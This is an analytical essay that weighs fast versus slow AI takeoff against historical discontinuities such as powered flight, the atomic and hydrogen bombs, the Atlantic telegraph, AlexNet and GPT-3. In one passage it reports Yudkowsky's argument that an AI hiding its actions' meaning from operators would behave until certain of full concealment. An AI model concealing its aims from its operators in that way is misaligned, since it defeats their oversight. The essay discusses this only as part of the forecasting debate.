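Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not slower versions of the Flyer. He is right about powered flight, since the Flyer was the brothers' first aircraft with an engine. But the gliders were important precursors. The 1902 glider flew hundreds of times and was easier to control than the Flyer.

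Christiano replied that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important", as quoted by a participant in a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He added that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. His reply is also right, because neither the Flyer of 1903 nor the gliders before it had any military or commercial use, so usefulness did not jump that December.

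Yudkowsky was describing whether a powered machine could fly under control, which changed from no to yes, while Christiano was describing how much the machine mattered to other people, which rose over decades.

Christiano believes that useful inventions generally take a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more workers, so a small team should be able to leap ahead only in a field that others neglect. Wilbur Wright thought much the same about flight. In a 1900 letter to his father, which the National Park Service reproduces, he wrote that flight was almost the only great problem that had not attracted a crowd of researchers, and that such crowds leave little easy progress for anyone else. AI now has enormous investment and thousands of researchers, so on Christiano's argument it should produce fewer surprises than a neglected field.

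Langley is a problem for that argument, because he had far more money than the Wrights and the backing of a respected institution, yet neither of his two launches in 1903 produced a flight. In the follow-up discussion, Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that Yudkowsky would say the Wrights knew a secret, or important information that few others had. Their wing measurements and control system fit that description. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano's general point was that research often doesn't speed up much beyond about 50 core researchers, so a large field may still miss something that a small group finds. The Wright case supports him on this, although the secret only gave the brothers a lead in a technology that was not yet worth much.

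### How a chain reaction becomes critical

The other engineering example, the nuclear pile, has a sharper threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A larger pile has a higher *k* because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes through the surface. At the critical size, *k* equals 1.

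Yudkowsky points out in his conversation with Christiano that a chain reaction with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001. At 1.001, one fission leads to about 22,000 fissions in the 10,000th generation. At 0.999, the expected number is 0.00005, so the chain has almost certainly died out. Adding one more layer of uranium can raise *k* from 0.999 to 1.001.

A pile gives signs before it becomes critical, which complicates the lesson. Below that point, it multiplies stray neutrons by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at a *k* of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they stacked the layers of graphite and uranium in 1942, and Fermi predicted which layer would make the pile critical. The pile would have looked inert throughout to anyone without a neutron counter.

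The other is that *k* determines only whether the reaction grows. How fast it grows also depends on the time between generations. In Fermi's pile, a small share of the neutrons appeared seconds after the fissions that produced them, and this delay kept the growth slow. On the first day the reaction doubled about every two minutes, and the team could stop it by pushing in a control rod. In a bomb, a generation takes roughly ten billionths of a second, and the whole explosion lasts about a millionth of a second.

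Yudkowsky is right that an almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one, and that it behaved differently. But Fermi ran the critical pile at half a watt that day, too little to light a torch bulb, so neither pile had any practical effect that afternoon. Neither the glider nor the Flyer had any practical effect either.

### The Manhattan Project

Going from a half-watt reactor to a weapon took another two and a half years and most of the money. The US Army had taken over the bomb project in the summer of 1942 and named it the Manhattan Project. It built factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs, reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico to design the bombs. The first large Hanford reactor started in September 1944, with a planned output of 250 million watts. About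 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives estimates of $20 billion and $26 billion for the total cost of the Manhattan Project, in 2014 dollars. About 90 percent went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. Someone looking for precursors of the bomb in 1944 would have found plenty, including whole new towns, but no working nuclear weapon.

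### Seven thousand years in one step

AI Impacts compared the atomic bomb with earlier explosives by energy per unit of weight, using TNT as the standard. Gunpowder has about half the strength of TNT, and the strongest chemical explosive before the bomb, which dates from 1942, has about 1.8 times TNT's strength. Chemists had therefore improved explosives by a factor of about 3.6 in more than 1,100 years. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, or about 2,500 times as much as the same weight of the 1942 explosive.

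If progress is exponential, a 2,500-fold jump equals about six successive 3.6-fold improvements. At more than 1,100 years each, those would take roughly 7,000 years. AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it assumed linear progress or left out the early gunpowder. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and the figures for chemical explosives don't.

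Grace (2015) argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that critical mass, often given as the reason for this jump, explains only why a particular lump of uranium goes suddenly from inert to explosive. Nuclear explosives as a class are much stronger than chemical ones, which also work by chain reactions, and that difference needs another explanation. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first test. Even if bombs had grown gradually stronger over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of ordinary progress.

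In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace attributes the jump in explosive power mostly to physics. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, while nuclear reactions rearrange the nuclei, where the forces are far stronger. In the table of energy sources that Grace uses, the weakest nuclear source holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one, with nothing in between. Complete fission of uranium would release about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released less than a thousandth of the energy that its weight in uranium could in principle release. It was a crude first prototype, as Christiano's view predicts, but it still represented thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate.

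Critical mass plays a secondary part in Grace's account. Inventors often introduce a new technology while it is barely better than the old one. Grace argues that they could not do this with nuclear weapons, because a bomb with too little material would not explode. A reader objected, correctly, that very small nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A bomb that fizzled could be weaker still, so critical mass made weak bombs unattractive but not impossible.

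Money probably affected the date of the first atomic bomb more than the size of the jump. Grace thinks a country that spent a little on nuclear weapons each year would have had no bombs for a long time, then powerful ones. The war made the United States so willing to pay for speed that it developed several ways of enriching uranium at once.

### Energy per dollar

The jump may disappear if the measure is cost. AI Impacts collected these estimates:

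| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb in 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb in 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost slightly more than the same energy from TNT. But the evidence is thin. The cost of making one more bomb, about $25 million, comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission gives that figure when an admiral asks what his bomb cost. The TNT price comes from congressional hearings around the end of the First World War and excludes the casing, the fuse and the other parts of a bomb. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost. Nobody has shown a jump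 in energy per dollar, though there may have been one.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, rejects one possible explanation for a steady trend in cost. The explanation is that people start every project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so no project is ever a sudden bargain, because someone would have done it earlier, when it was merely good value. The bomb seems to fit, because it was powerful but expensive. But Grace argues that physicists had generally thought such a weapon impossible a few years earlier, so nobody had weighed up the cost and decided to wait.

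### Hiroshima and Tokyo

Generals care more about what a bomb destroys than about its energy. The closest comparison to Hiroshima is the American firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers over the city | 279 | 3, one of them with the bomb |
| Bombs | about 1,700 tons, mostly incendiaries | one, with the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT |
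| Deaths | about 80,000 to 100,000 | about 70,000 at first, perhaps 140,000 by the end of the year |
| Area destroyed | about 41 square kilometres | about 12 square kilometres |

The death tolls of the two raids were of the same order, and the firebombing destroyed more than three times the area. The United States could already destroy a city in a night, but the atomic bomb sharply reduced the number of aircraft needed. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons.

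That estimate also gives a better measure of the jump. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as about 3,400 times its weight in TNT, but a little over 400 times its weight in ordinary bombs would have done the same damage. This is because a single large explosion spends much of its energy on ground it has already flattened, instead of spreading the damage as many small bombs do. Still, a 400-fold gain in damage for a given weight was far larger than the factor of 3.6 that chemists had needed eleven centuries to achieve.

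The costs of the two raids are harder to compare. The Americans lost 14 bombers over Tokyo, worth roughly $600,000 each, or less than $10 million in total in the money of the time. Bombs, fuel and crews added to that. If the anecdote about the $25 million bomb is roughly right, an atomic raid in 1945 was probably not much cheaper than a firebombing raid, even without counting a share of the project's $2 billion. The savings came later, when existing factories could keep producing bombs.

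### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from Tokyo in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He treats the atomic bomb as a more efficient bombing campaign, but the hydrogen bomb as a weapon that could annihilate a country. The hydrogen bomb came seven years later and was about a thousand times stronger. He expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to resemble the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb.

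His description of the atomic bomb fits the figures for Tokyo. The thousandfold step is also roughly right, but the yields in between make it look less like a single leap:

| Date | Explosion | Yield in kilotons | Multiple of Hiroshima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima | 15 | 1 |
| 1948 | Largest test of that year | 49 | 3 |
| May 1951 | "George", mostly fission | 225 | 15 |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike", first full hydrogen device | 10,400 | 690 |
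| 16 November 1952 | "King", fission only | 500 | 33 |
| March 1954 | "Bravo", hydrogen bomb with solid fuel | 15,000 | 1,000 |

Within seven years of Hiroshima, designers had raised the yield of fission bombs 33-fold. Mike, the first test of a full-scale hydrogen device, was about 46 times as powerful as the largest explosion before it and about 20 times as powerful as the fission bomb tested two weeks later. This was a big increase, but well short of a thousandfold. Aschenbrenner's claim that one hydrogen bomb had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War is correct. Allied aircraft dropped about 3.4 million tons of bombs, but much of that weight was steel rather than explosive.

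Mike, however, weighed more than 70 tonnes and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its hydrogen fuel liquid, so it was not a usable weapon. Bombs that aircraft could carry followed in 1954. Energy per weight took longer than yield to rise a thousandfold. Grace puts the best explosive at 4,500 times TNT in 1945 and 5 million times in 1960, a factor of about 1,100 in fifteen years. The area a blast flattens also grows more slowly than its energy, so a thousand times the yield destroys only about a hundred times the area.

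The ability to annihilate a country depended on the stockpile. According to declassified US government figures, the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950, 840 in 1952 and 18,600 in 1960. The stockpile's combined yield was about 50 megatons at the end of 1952, the year of the Mike test, and about 17,500 megatons five years later. Hydrogen bombs and mass production together caused this 350-fold increase. It was very fast by the standards of military history, but it took years, during which the Soviet Union tested its own full hydrogen bomb, in November 1955.

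The comparison is weakest on what caused the second step. Aschenbrenner expects human-level AI systems to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. Atomic bombs did none of the research on hydrogen bombs and helped only as a component, since a hydrogen bomb uses a small atomic bomb to compress and ignite its fuel. Physicists had been discussing the idea since 1941 and were stuck on the design until Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found one that worked in early 1951. Mike was tested only about twenty months later. The story shows that a second breakthrough can be much bigger than the first, and that progress can be quick once people find a missing idea, but it gives no reason to expect the gap between the two breakthroughs to shrink from seven years to one.

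### Does AI have a critical point?

The bomb remains a very large discontinuity in both energy and damage per weight. Its relevance to AI depends on whether AI has something like the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, or a threshold like *k* = 1.

Yudkowsky's main candidate is self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI system lets it find further improvements. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total levels off at twice the original gain, but if each leads to a slightly larger one, the total grows without limit. Christiano had argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

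He also describes a threshold at which an AI's behaviour could change all at once even though its skill at concealment rose smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it is certain of hiding everything. A third possibility is that a system hardly works until someone adds one missing technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual AI projects, but said it does not happen at the frontier, where researchers have already made the easy gains.

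On self-improvement, Christiano argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, which would mean its abilities double in closer to a year than ten seconds. He expected AI first to make the whole field twice as fast, then to double the speed again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. In terms of the atomic pile, he accepts that the reaction may grow but thinks the first generations will be long. He expected a system that could transform itself in a month to come years before one that could do it in a day, and to set off the takeoff first.

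Grace objects to the other half of the analogy. The bomb broke its trend because nature has two separate scales of energy with nothing between them, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. In the follow-up discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point using a hypothetical figure. If one technology in twenty had an immediate large impact, he would start by giving AI a 5 percent chance of having one. "Entirely new physics" would be a good reason to raise that figure for nuclear weapons, but he saw nothing comparable in AI because he did not think the human brain was different in kind from a neural network.

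Bensinger thought the 5 percent figure was irrelevant. He argued that no law of physics requires first versions to be unimportant, and that we can learn little about a machine that can reason like a scientist from the fact that steam engines and telescopes didn't take over the world. He added that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. The record of technologies in general matters less when we know something specific about the one in question, just as someone who knows they are in a bookshop has no reason to worry that most shops don't sell books.

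Bensinger is right that a mechanism, where there is one, counts for more than a base rate. But this also limits how much the bomb can support the case for a fast takeoff. The bomb's threshold comes from neutrons and its jump from nuclear forces. AI has neither, so the case for a critical point in AI has to come from measurements of AI research itself. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. This is close to the first stage that Christiano described, and it counts against the version of the threshold in which the mediocre stage lasts an hour. It does not settle whether each gain will lead to a larger one, because a *k* just below 1 can also produce large amplification.

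## Performance records: how often technologies jumped ahead of their trend

A single memorable case, such as the atomic bomb, can't show how often technologies jump ahead of their earlier progress. That takes many records and a single way of measuring them. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected such records on subjects from the height of buildings to the speed of messages, and people on both sides of the takeoff debate have used its results.

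### Counting a jump in years

The researchers started with a suspected jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They looked for a metric that the invention should have improved and for which old figures survive, then estimated how fast that metric had been improving beforehand. They calculated how many years the improvement over the previous record would have taken at that rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed between the two records.

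AI Impacts gives an example with invented numbers. Five years ago a record stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts would call this jump substantial, since it is well over ten years, but it falls just short of what they call large.

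The result depends as much on how slow earlier progress was as on how good the new machine is. Suppose the record had been rising by only 0.1 units a year, and the new machine reached 620 instead of 800. Few users would notice a 3 percent improvement. But a gain of 20 units equals 200 years of progress at the old rate, so the machine would be 195 years ahead of its trend and would count as a large discontinuity.

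*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case with a nearly flat trend. The tallest human structures took 7,000 years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Then, around 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres high. The extra 49.5 metres equals about 43,000 years of progress if the earlier heights are fitted with a straight line, or about 11,500 if they are fitted with an exponential curve. The 13 metres is also doubtful, because that structure seems to have had a temple of about the same height on top, and counting the temple would cut the 43,000 years to about 12,000. The pyramid was a huge leap on any of these assumptions, but the number of years is too uncertain to take literally.

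AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains further choices that affect the results. The researchers treated every trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not usually look for a better-fitting curve. They also ignored any jump that only made up for lost time, so a technology that stalled for a century and then made a century's progress in a day would have a discontinuity of zero.

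Many old records are so patchy that a new point can land far from the trend by chance. Grace therefore judged, without a formula, whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust".

The choice of cases matters most for the takeoff debate. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, and also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. Around fifty suggestions were still awaiting review when the researchers described their method. They wanted to know how easy it is to find large jumps and where they occur. They say their sample contains far more jumps than an ordinary one would, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

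### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained one of more than 100. Most of these jumps came from messy records, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Date | Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
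| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working Atlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German cannon | Height reached by any human-made means | 227 |
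| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

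Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress, and each trend had roughly one per thousand years.

People who expect a fast takeoff can cite the nearly one third of trends that had a huge jump, and people who expect a slow one can cite the 86 percent of progress that came in other ways. Both figures come from a sample that AI Impacts chose for its jumps. Grace concluded that large jumps are "more common than I thought previously", though still not very common. One reader remembered the study as finding almost none, and was surprised by how many it lists when he or she returned to it two years later.

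Four of the ten events set speed records for crossing the Atlantic, so they are not independent evidence. A technology can set such a record only if it can cross the whole ocean. The Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles an hour was close to the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909, so if the Flyer had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aeroplanes were far faster than ships.

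The missile is a clearer example of the same threshold effect. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can fly far only if it starts out very fast. Grace estimates that it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft on that route in 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was certain to break the speed record by an enormous margin. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds rise steadily in the early 1950s could have predicted this jump.

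The Paris Gun probably had more to do with demand. It shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, and its shells rose about 25 miles into the air. It was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and the Germans built it mainly to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have made such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted one. (Grace gives the previous record as about one mile, which must be a slip, because AI Impacts' own figures include a balloon at more than four miles in 1803.)

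### Faster progress after a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the mid-1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after the ceramic of 1987. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore signal more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

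Part of the pattern may come from the method, because when records are far apart, any sharp acceleration looks like a jump followed by faster progress. For example, if a metric that has been rising by 1 unit a year speeds up to 12 units a year and is next recorded ten years later, the new value will be 120 units higher. That is 110 years ahead of the old trend, even though the technology never jumped.

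Trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, also had more discontinuities. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts counts no large discontinuity in the six trends that came closer to what users wanted from the product, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. This fits Christiano's view that people improve a thing fairly steadily when they care about it and work on it directly.

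But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Broad measures of usefulness are hard to reconstruct from old records, so jumps in them are easier to miss. The count of zero also appears to leave out two early cotton gins, though AI Impacts elsewhere puts each of them more than a thousand years ahead of its trend.

### The cotton gin, penicillin and the breech-loading rifle

Americans learn that Whitney's gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibres from their seeds, created the cotton economy of the South and so prolonged slavery. Figures in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* seem to confirm this, with American cotton exports growing from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million pounds by about 1800.

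AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts Whitney's gin only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day. The researchers found no plausible figures for his original design. An improved version was 23 years ahead two years later, so the original was at most 25 years ahead. If the original accounted for half of the improved version's gain over the previous gin, it was 13 years ahead.

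The two much larger jumps came from a foot-powered gin recorded in 1747 and a self-feeding gin that Joseph Eve introduced in 1788, both little-known machines. AI Impacts suspects that gaps in the records make both jumps look larger than they were.

Cotton production was also growing fast before Whitney's gin, and it kept growing at a similar pace afterwards. Most plantations apparently had one of the new gins within five years, yet some planters were still using foot gins in the 1860s. Whitney's machine damaged the fibres, and textile makers complained about the quality. Historian Angela Lakwete, whose book on the gin supplied many of AI Impacts' figures, describes the history of cotton and the gin in America as continuous. According to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, so the popular story has been checked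 less than one might expect.

Penicillin doesn't show up as a sudden drop in syphilis deaths. According to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), the largest sudden drop in American syphilis deaths was equal to five years of progress and came around 1940. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American companies began mass production over the next three years. In June 1942 the country had only enough home-produced penicillin for ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain some of the drop, but AI Impacts finds the timing strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

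The earlier treatment for syphilis, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 percent of the patients who finished it. But it took about a year and was sometimes poisonous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients stayed long enough to receive a curative dose. A course of penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could complete it, and about 85 percent of patients then tested clear. On these figures, a clinic that switched to penicillin would have gone from curing fewer than one patient in four to about four in five.

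So penicillin greatly increased the share of all syphilis patients who recovered, though it made little difference to the cure rate among those who finished treatment. AI Impacts doubts that even this increase was a large discontinuity, because the first arsenic drug had been a similarly dramatic advance over mercury in 1910, but AI Impacts had no numbers to test this. Syphilis records also don't cover penicillin's other uses, such as treating infected wounds.

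A finding of "no jump" means very little for the breech-loading rifle, because AI Impacts did not have enough data to plot a trend and calls its findings initial impressions. Soldiers load these rifles from the back instead of ramming the bullet down the barrel. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) compares the British Ferguson rifle of 1777, which fired about six rounds a minute, with a musket, which a well-trained soldier could fire four times a minute.

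They also compared the rifle with muskets, though for some purposes ordinary rifles are the better comparison. Muskets were quick to load but inaccurate, while ordinary rifles were accurate but slow to load. The American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars* gives the Ferguson's rate of fire as seven rounds a minute and says it helped to overcome the slow fire of other rifles. A measure that combined speed with accuracy might show a jump. Even so, the Ferguson had little effect on warfare, because gunsmiths made only about 200 of them and no army adopted a breech-loader as standard until the 1840s.

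### The Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from London to New York was by steamship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable then put the speed of a short message about 2,085 years ahead of its trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. Among the ten events whose jumps have exact or approximate sizes, only the atomic bomb's was larger.

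The cable hardly worked. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. One engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the weak signal, and this destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. The cable had lasted roughly six weeks, and durable service did not begin until 1866.

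AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. At the rate the cable carried the Queen's greeting, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable could therefore get a single price to a merchant much sooner, but it was no use to a newspaper that wanted a long report. The metric also excludes messages sent over land, where telegraphs were already in use.

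The jump disappears with a different metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the information a system carries per second by the distance it carries it, and finds no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that this analysis contains uncorrected errors, but thinks the conclusion probably survives them. Engineers were steadily improving the capacity of telegraph lines, but messages could cross the ocean only by ship until the first line crossed it.

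The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable complicates the arguments of both sides in the takeoff debate. It was an enormous jump in a quantity people cared about, enough for New Yorkers to hold a parade. But transatlantic telegraphy didn't change business until eight years later, after repeated failures and a long search for money, so anyone who saw the 1858 cable work had several years' warning.

### Printed books and their prices

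The results for printing depend on whether one measures the number of books or their cost. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses historians' estimates of how many books western Europe produced in the hundred years before each date. The figure for 1500 is 180 years ahead of the trend, and the figure for 1550 is 138 years ahead.

These apparently large discontinuities are uncertain because the estimates are a century apart until 1500. The figure for the year 900, long before European printing, is 161 years ahead of the trend. The numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns explain almost 60 percent of the early variation, so much of it had little to do with technique. The change in growth is easier to see, since book production doubled every 104 years before the invention of the press and every 43 years afterward.

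Book prices should reflect the press's effect more closely, since it replaced months of copying by hand. One estimate is that the cost of making a book fell by a factor of about 340. The real price of books in England fell steeply after printing arrived, but AI Impacts could not establish an earlier trend to compare this with. The price series includes only 32 quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different sizes and quality. Prices had also dropped around 1350, perhaps because English bookmakers began to use paper instead of parchment. Printing is a discontinuity if the trend starts after that drop, but if it starts before, printing may only have continued an existing decline.

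AI Impacts' overview of the study dates the printing press to 1492, but Johannes Gutenberg was working on it by about 1439 and printing books in the 1450s. The mistake doesn't affect the calculation, which uses figures for whole centuries. Grace had warned readers to expect such mistakes, and thought that more checking might change one or two of the ten main events but probably not more than three.

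### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* is the entry most likely to be removed from the list. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this steamship to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it took the trend from the Royal Navy's largest warships. Their size had grown by an average of about 0.4 percent a year, a rate at which a fivefold increase would take about 400 years.

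The warships' growth had been speeding up, however. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds eleven discontinuities in their tonnage and six in their weight if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic. A hyperbolic curve approaches infinity at a particular date. Measured against the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of trend.

The curve also limits that figure. It reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the launch, so no ship of any size could have been much more than a decade ahead of it. The hyperbola failed completely as a forecast, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

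In an independent check, *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere measured ships by length and found the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead of its trend. It was 211 metres long, nearly twice as long as its predecessors. Weight rises much faster than length, because a ship that is twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the volume. The same ship can therefore be about 400, 40 or 12 years ahead, depending on the measure and the trend curve used.

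The ship was a commercial failure. The Far Eastern route never had enough passengers, and the ship lost money for years until its owners sold it. The buyers used it to lay the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866, so one of the ten large jumps helped produce another.

### AlexNet's short baseline

AI Impacts studied two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. The image recognition trend includes AlexNet, the neural network that convinced many researchers of the power of deep learning. In 2012 it mislabeled 16.4 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, an annual image-labeling contest. The best program's error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and 25.8 percent in 2011.

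The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the trend is based on a single change, a fall in the error rate from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. At that rate of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 points would have taken almost four years, but it came in one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore gives a discontinuity of three years. The figure rises to four years using the logarithm of the error rate and to six using the reciprocal. AI Impacts considers both measures more sensible because errors become harder to remove as fewer remain.

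On the simplest of these measures, AlexNet could not have been ten years ahead even if it had made no errors. Removing all 25.8 points of error would have equalled less than eleven years of progress, or less than ten after subtracting the year that had passed. AI Impacts acknowledges that two results leave the shape of the curve "entirely ambiguous". A similar contest had run since 2005 and might have given a longer baseline, although its images and rules were different. The evidence for calling AlexNet continuous is therefore very thin, and gradualists should not rely on it.

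### Was GPT-3 a jump?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks such studies miss the point even when their numbers are right. In a 2021 online argument with Christiano and others, Gwern described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Nothing guaranteed that they would, and people who did not foresee the new method were still surprised by it, even though almost any history can look like a smooth line afterwards. Neural networks kept image recognition on its trend, but the trend itself was no reason to expect that the older methods would have done so.

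The cotton gin may be a case of this. Cotton production stayed on the same path after Whitney invented his gin in 1793, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the gin changed little. But production might have slowed without it, because the existing gins could not have kept up with the harvest.

Gwern's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on the model, GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, and its abilities surprised most people, including Gwern. Another participant in the argument had plotted language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. On that plot, GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

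Gwern replied that perplexity matters little to anyone who wants to know what a model can do. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern challenged the others to find anyone who had predicted in 2018 how large a model would have to be to do that. No one could use a perplexity trend to predict at what point a model would become able to write useful programs or break into computers.

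One of the others pointed to a Google chatbot. As its perplexity fell, people rated its replies as more sensible and specific, in almost direct proportion, so the smooth measure can track a useful one. Christiano said that researchers also extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about. He thought GPT-3 had surprised people who had no good reason to expect the trend to break, which is an argument for trusting trends. He offered to predict revenue, benchmark scores or any other measurable quantity. Yudkowsky answered that the events that matter are milestones, which are hard to define in advance.

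Gwern is right that a smooth metric can hide an important change. For example, the fall in syphilis deaths didn't show that the disease had become easier to cure. But a theory of sudden jumps is hard to test if its supporters can recognise the jumps only afterwards. METR's later time-horizon metric partly addresses this problem because it is a closer measure of usefulness than perplexity is. Its fairly regular rise supports Christiano's view, at least for tasks with clear success criteria.

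### Money, and the number of things that could jump

Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the AI Impacts study, raised a different objection. He argued that a jump in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning, persuasion or writing code, would be enough to matter, so such jumps are more likely than a test of one metric suggests. People who ask whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity usually check only one metric.

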